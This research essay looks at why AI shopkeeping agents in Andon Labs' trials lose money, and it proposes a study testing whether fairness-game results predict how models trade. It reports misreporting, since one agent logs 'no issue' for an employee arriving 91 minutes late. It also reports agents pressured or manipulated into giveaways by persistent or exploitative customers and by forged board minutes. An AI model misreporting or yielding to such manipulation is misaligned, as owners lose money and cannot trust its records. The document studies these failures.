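In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and run them online with real money. Fifteen of these businesses had made 12 sales between them, and all fifteen were losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. Ten had made no sales, so generosity to customers can't explain their losses.

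### Which explanation fits which episode

Besides generosity, the likely causes of the giveaways are compliance with persistent requests, poor bookkeeping or judgement, and customers who set out to exploit the agent. Such customers increase the losses from the other causes, because an agent that can't refuse requests loses little money until somebody keeps asking.

| Episode | What it favours | What it counts against |
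|---|---|---|
| Claudius drops discount codes after criticism, then brings them back | Compliance or poor memory | A settled wish to be generous |
| Claudius prices metal cubes without checking their cost | Poor bookkeeping | Inequity aversion |
| Claudius ignores $100 for a $15 six-pack | Poor judgement | Generosity and compliance |
| An agent turns $1,000 of credit into $50,000 when a customer insists | Compliance, bad arithmetic and exploitation | Generosity as the only cause |
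| The newsroom machine starts out strict and ends up free | Compliance and exploitation | Generosity |
| Luna charges $28 for a mug but approves every day off | Compliance | One general level of generosity |
| Luna insists on a day off that the employee had given up | Generosity | Compliance |
| Mona offers more pay than the candidate asked for | Generosity or poor judgement | Compliance |

More of the giveaways came from compliance with requests than from generosity, and most of the losses that did not follow a request came from poor judgement. Both episodes in which the agent gave more than people wanted involved staff, not customers. After two phases, Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice, which could explain both yielding to requests and being kind without them.

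An episode supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If a generous agent and a compliant one would each give discount codes to pleading customers 90 percent of the time, seeing an agent do so gives no reason to prefer either explanation. But if a generous agent would start out strict in a newsroom 20 percent of the time, and a compliant one that received few requests would do so 80 percent of the time, a strict start favors compliance. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then consider compliance 80 percent likely. These percentages are made up, and no one has measured the real ones.

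Ten episodes from one shop are not ten independent tests, because they share a model, a prompt and a group of customers who could copy each other's tricks. The episodes were also selected for the reports, and routine sales, such as a can of cola bought at the marked price, were less likely to be included.

A single case can still refute a general claim. The newsroom shows that an instruction to make a profit doesn't always stop a model from setting every price to zero, and Andon Labs' machines show that an explicit ban on discounts doesn't always prevent them. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson argues that simulated tests miss how agents behave under real economic and social pressure, and one real shop is very useful for observing that behavior. But it can't establish how often an agent gives in, because the number of attempts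 is missing, or show what a different model or a human shopkeeper would have done with the same customers.

Andon Labs came closer to answering that last question when it replayed the dismissal scenario with seven top models. It says most of them would have made the same decision as Luna. So in that one situation, the choice of model mattered less than the conversation before it. But if the replays kept the leading question, it would tend to push different models towards the same answer.

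## Comparing game results with trading records, and designing a proper test

Several Claude models have traded with real people, and researchers have had some of the same models play fairness games. A comparison of the two sets of results is too limited to support any conclusion about whether the games predict trading, but it helps show what a proper test would need.

### Game results for models that have traded

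Two studies include models from the trials. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including both fairness games. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and asked for 150 answers in each condition.

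| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Conduct with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None found | None found | Sold metal cubes below cost and ignored $100 for a $15 six-pack |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None found | None found | Offered a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Larger than its ultimatum offer | 40–50% | Ran a shop that mostly stopped losing money, but fell for forged board minutes in a newsroom |
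| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not in the paper | 40–50% | Made fewer deals than Opus 4.5 in Project Deal, at worse prices |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not in the paper | 40–50% | Made about two more deals per person than Haiku 4.5 and sold for about $2.68 more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not in the paper | 40–50% | First model to run Andon Market, a shop with steep prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None found | None found | Recommended dismissing an employee after a leading question |
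| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | Recorded "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late |

Affonso gives the 40 to 50 percent figure as a single range for all the Anthropic models in the study. The paper prints no dictator gifts, but the data are public, so anyone could calculate a figure for each model. The estimates for Opus 4.5 and the two Sonnets would be rough, because these models played each game only once against each opponent.

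In the bicycle example, a seller that leaves the buyer 40 to 50 percent of the surplus charges between $80 and $84. That $4 range is far too narrow to explain the $27 gap in Project Deal, where Opus sold a bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Even if the surplus on that bike was $70, a seller leaving the buyer 40 percent would have charged only $7 more than one leaving 50 percent.

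Sonnet 4.5 is the only one of these models with a published comparison between the dictator and ultimatum games. Polachek and colleagues found that it gave more as a dictator than it offered as a proposer. (That passage says "Sonnet 5.5", but the only Sonnet in the study is 4.5.) A proposer who might face a rejection has no reason to offer less than it would give freely, so no values of alpha and beta in Fehr and Schmidt's formula can produce this pattern. A forecast based on the dictator game would have Sonnet 4.5 concede more as a seller than one based on the ultimatum game, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

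Affonso separately reports cooperation, measured as how often a model chose the option that helped the group in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Opus 4.5 cooperated 70.4 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 39.8 percent. In Project Deal, Opus sold for more than Haiku, the opposite of what we would expect if cooperative models accepted lower prices.

Much of that gap in cooperation probably comes from the difference in opponents. Opus played only against fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other models, some of which hardly ever cooperated. The other player had just defected in about half of Haiku's rounds but in only 27 percent of Opus's. Haiku cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after the other player cooperated and 5.1 percent of the time after a defection. If its opponents had defected only as often as Opus's did, Haiku would have cooperated about 0.73 × 68.5 + 0.27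 × 5.1, or 51 percent, of the time. The same calculation for Opus gives 67 percent, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to about 16.

Affonso also concludes that cooperative models don't demand less when they bargain. If that is right, even an accurate measure of cooperation wouldn't predict prices. But the cited evidence comes from games between models, and the four models that cooperate about 70 percent of the time didn't play in them.

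### Why a few pairs can't measure validity

Only four models in the table have both a game result and a trading record. All four come from one developer, and they did different jobs with different tools, customers and instructions. Among models that offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, the trading records include both steep prices at Andon Market and stock given away in the newsroom, and one could invent an explanation for either after the fact.

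Project Deal at least had two models doing the same job. But a correlation across two models is always 1 or −1 unless they tie, so it doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. Three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

Results from related models can't fill the gaps either. The only Claude model that Einwiller and colleagues tested in the dictator game was Claude 3 Haiku, and its results can't be used in place of Sonnet 3.7's. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 nano, and rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher therefore has to run the games and the sales on the same version of each model.

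### Measuring the profile

A better study would start by having each model play both games in, say, twenty wordings, with ten answers to each, because repeating one wording doesn't remove a model's reaction to that wording. This part is cheap, since Affonso's 51,906 trials cost about $1,950.

The wordings should include versions in which the model acts for an owner, as it will in the sales. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself, but only about 20 percent when it advised a person. A forecast based on the wrong role would probably be far off. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role, because only the advice prompts called the task "an economic problem", which may have led to textbook answers. The new study should change the role and keep everything else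 the same.

Some games should have unfamiliar payoffs, to show whether a model calculates or repeats a well-known answer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* used an ultimatum game that gave 40 points for a rejection. Only offers between 30 and 40 are informative in this game, because the usual human rule accepts them while a correct calculation rejects them. Both reject lower offers and accept higher ones. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it earned 7 and 3 points less than it would have by rejecting them. In the benchmark's original design, each model received offers from a copy of itself, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range, so the researcher should choose the offers.

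Before the first sale, the researchers would publish a forecast for every model. The simplest forecast is that a seller will keep the same share it kept in the dictator game. The researchers should also say whether they are predicting the price, the ranking of the models or the effect of a change in instructions. Otherwise they could later pick whichever prediction worked best.

### Running the sales

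Every model would then sell the same goods with the same tools, memory and cost records, to the same mix of buyers. To calculate the surplus share, the researchers need to know what each item is worth to the buyer and the seller, which Anthropic's report on Project Deal doesn't give. They could set these values with real money by promising each human buyer $100 for bringing back the bicycle and paying the owner whatever the agent gets above $60. A buyer who pays $80 would then keep $20. This makes the goods more artificial than a snowboard somebody wants, but it fixes the surplus at exactly $40.

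A proper test should record failed deals as well as prices, because an agent that keeps a larger share of the surplus on each deal can still earn less overall by closing fewer deals. This happened with one of the sellers that Bergemann and colleagues trained.

To compare how agents give discounts, researchers also need to count the requests each agent receives. The simplest way is to have some buyers follow a script, so that every agent receives the same plea of poverty, the same claim about a rival offer and the same third request after two refusals. The researchers could then compare the share of requests each agent grants and how much money it gives up.

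The study should also include buyers for whom the bicycle is worth only $50. Selling to them would violate the owner's $60 minimum, so refusing them shows whether the agent follows instructions. Refusing a buyer who offers $68 is different, because the owner would have gained $8.

### What the profile has to beat

A profile is useful only if it improves on forecasts that people could make without it. Those forecasts could be based on the asking price, the text of the instructions, or a general capability score, since stronger models have usually got better prices.

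Capability could easily produce a misleading result. Suppose that dictator gifts correlate at −0.5 with the seller's share of the surplus, so more generous models keep less. Suppose also that capability correlates at 0.7 with that share and at −0.7 with gifts. The correlation between gifts and the seller's share among equally capable models is then

(−0.5 − (−0.7 × 0.7)) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = −0.01 / 0.51,

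or about −0.02. The gifts would look like a decent predictor and yet add nothing for anyone who already knew how capable the models were.

If the owner sets the asking price, the forecast should take it into account. If the agent sets it, the price is part of the behavior we want to predict, so the researchers could make one forecast before the agent lists the item and another afterwards.

Researchers should judge all these forecasts by their errors on models left out of the fitting. Adding a profile to a formula can worsen its predictions for a new model, even though it can never worsen the fit to old data.

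### How many models it takes

The margin of error on a correlation r follows from a standard transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

With n independent models, Fisher's z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). If the correlation across 12 models is 0.5, z is 0.549 and its standard error is one third, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from −0.104 to 1.203. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.10 and 0.83, so the profile could be useless or an excellent predictor.

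To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation, a study needs roughly (2.8 / z)² + 3 models.

| Correlation | 95% interval if 12 models show it | Independent models needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −0.47 to 0.66 | about 400 |
| 0.30 | −0.33 to 0.75 | about 85 |
| 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.83 | about 29 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.89 | about 16 |

The first row is the average from the human studies, and the last is the value for the most realistic charity game. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of 12 models has about a 38 percent chance of finding a significant correlation. Any significant result will also overstate the true correlation, because with 12 models only correlations above about 0.58 count as significant.

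These figures assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. Affonso's four larger Claude models all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, so testing the fourth added little to what the first three had shown. (Google's models were much less alike.) If each developer contributes k models, the effective number is roughly

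n / (1 + (k − 1) × g × s),

where g and s measure how alike a developer's models are in the games and in the sales, from 0 for no more alike than other models to 1 for identical. Take 12 models, four from each of three developers, with g and s both at 0.7. The formula gives 12 / 2.47, or about 5. With five independent models, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant. Matching 29 independent models would take about 72 models in groups of four.

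It would be hard to find that many. Affonso's 25 models, an unusually large collection, came from only seven developers.

### Many instructions for each model

Researchers are limited to existing developers' models, but they can vary the instructions as much as they like. They could give each of eight models thirty different instructions, such as "treat buyers as neighbours" or "the owner needs this money for rent", and measure the gift in the dictator game and the sale price under each one. Thirty pairs of measurements are enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 within a single model, and researchers could then check whether the result holds in the other seven.

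This tells someone writing an agent's instructions whether a quick game will show how a new sentence affects prices. It doesn't help someone choosing between models. Suppose an instruction raises model A's gift from 30 to 50 percent and model B's from 50 to 70, and lowers both models' prices from $95 to $85. Within each model, higher gifts go with lower prices. With or without the instruction, B gives more than A, but both charge the same price.

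Blunt instructions to be greedy or kind would make agents' gifts in the game and their trading prices move together, but anyone who had read the instructions could predict that. The study should ask people to forecast the prices from the instructions alone and check whether the game results predict them more accurately.

Instructions may also affect only one side of a model's profile. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues gave models personality descriptions that ranged from less to more selfish. This changed the models' offers in the ultimatum game but not their responses to offers. If this carries over to sales, an instruction to be tough might raise an agent's asking price without changing the lowest bid it accepts. The test should therefore measure both offers and responses in the game, and both the asking price and the lowest accepted bid in the sale.

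### Games that turn into a sale step by step

The other way round the shortage of models is to use a better game. In the human experiments, adding features of a street collection to a dictator game raised its correlation with donations from 0.21 to 0.65. If something similar happened here, the number of models needed would fall from hundreds to about 16. The bicycle sale suggests a series like this:

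| Step | What the model does | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Splits a $40 windfall with a stranger | – |
| 2 | Splits $40 that belongs to an owner | Somebody else's money |
| 3 | Sets a price from $60 to $100 for the owner's bicycle, which the buyer has to pay | The language of a sale |
| 4 | Sets a price that the buyer can refuse | The risk of losing the deal |
| 5 | Does the same without knowing the buyer's value | A need to guess |
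| 6 | Haggles with a buyer who can plead and bluff | Pressure |
| 7 | Sells many items over a month, with tools and records | Time and bookkeeping |

Steps 2 and 3 have identical payoffs and differ only in wording, so comparing them also tests the norm account.

Each model would play all seven steps, and the researchers would measure how well its results at each step predict the model's real sales. A jump in predictive accuracy at step 6 would suggest that sellers differ mainly in how they handle pressure, which neither standard game measures. The result may depend on the order in which features are added, so a second series with a different order would be worth running.

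By step 6 the game is nearly the same as the sale itself, so a high correlation there wouldn't be very surprising. The game could still save money, because ten minutes of haggling with a scripted buyer costs far less than learning from a month of real losses that an agent can't refuse bad offers.

### Testing forecasts on new settings

All these results would come from sales that the researchers designed, but an owner also wants to know about sales the researchers didn't think of. Two studies of people show how to test a forecast on settings that weren't used to build it. Both use language models to predict human choices, so neither is evidence about how a deployed model will trade, but their methods would carry over.

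Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started from a game in which two players each request an amount between 11 and 20. Each receives the amount requested, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. They wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mixture of prompts that best matched human choices in the original game. For comparison, they tried prompts with no basis in theory, such as ones about historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types. These sometimes matched human choices in one version of the game but failed in others.

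They then defined 883,320 new games by combining features such as the range of permitted choices and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and had 4,500 people each play one. The agents, which they had built months earlier, assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the same language model did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as game-theoretic equilibrium did. Because the games were a random sample, the result applies to the whole set.

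A study of trading agents could do the same. Twenty kinds of goods, five sizes of surplus, four ways of opening, five types of buyer and four instructions make 8,000 possible sales. If the researchers record their forecasts before running 200 sales chosen at random, the average forecast error in those 200 is an unbiased estimate of the average error in all 8,000.

In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask which facts about people's past play are worth including in a profile. One language model scores features of each person's behaviour from 0 to 10, and another uses the scores to simulate people in games with new rules. They then rate how closely the simulated play matches real play, on a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as a second group of people would come.

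For one of their games, the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues, they chose the features using versions with two or three colours of chips and tested them on versions with four. Simulations given only the best feature, a person's tendency to propose large packages of chips, scored 77.5, compared with 40.5 without a profile and 53.1 with all 20 features. Simulations given the feature most like an ultimatum responder's threshold, the gain a person requires before accepting a trade, were less accurate than those without a profile. This is a reason not to assume that fairness is the trait that matters in bargaining. But the simulations had to match the total gains from trade, and a person's threshold might be more useful for predicting how those gains are divided.

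Profiles also transferred poorly between kinds of game. When Na and colleagues used a profile built from the 11–20 games to simulate a public-goods game, it scored −68.0, compared with −1.0 for no profile. Even within the 11–20 games, the best profile matched the overall spread of requests but did worse than no profile at predicting the requests under particular payoff rules. In a trading study, a profile could get the average price right across 200 sales and still mislead an owner about the effect of changing the asking price. The researchers should therefore check the error in each kind of sale as well as the overall average.

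Random sampling can't cover a kind of sale that is missing from the list being sampled. For example, 8,000 polite negotiations over second-hand goods would include no forged board minutes, so a forecast that did well on all of them could still fail in the newsroom.
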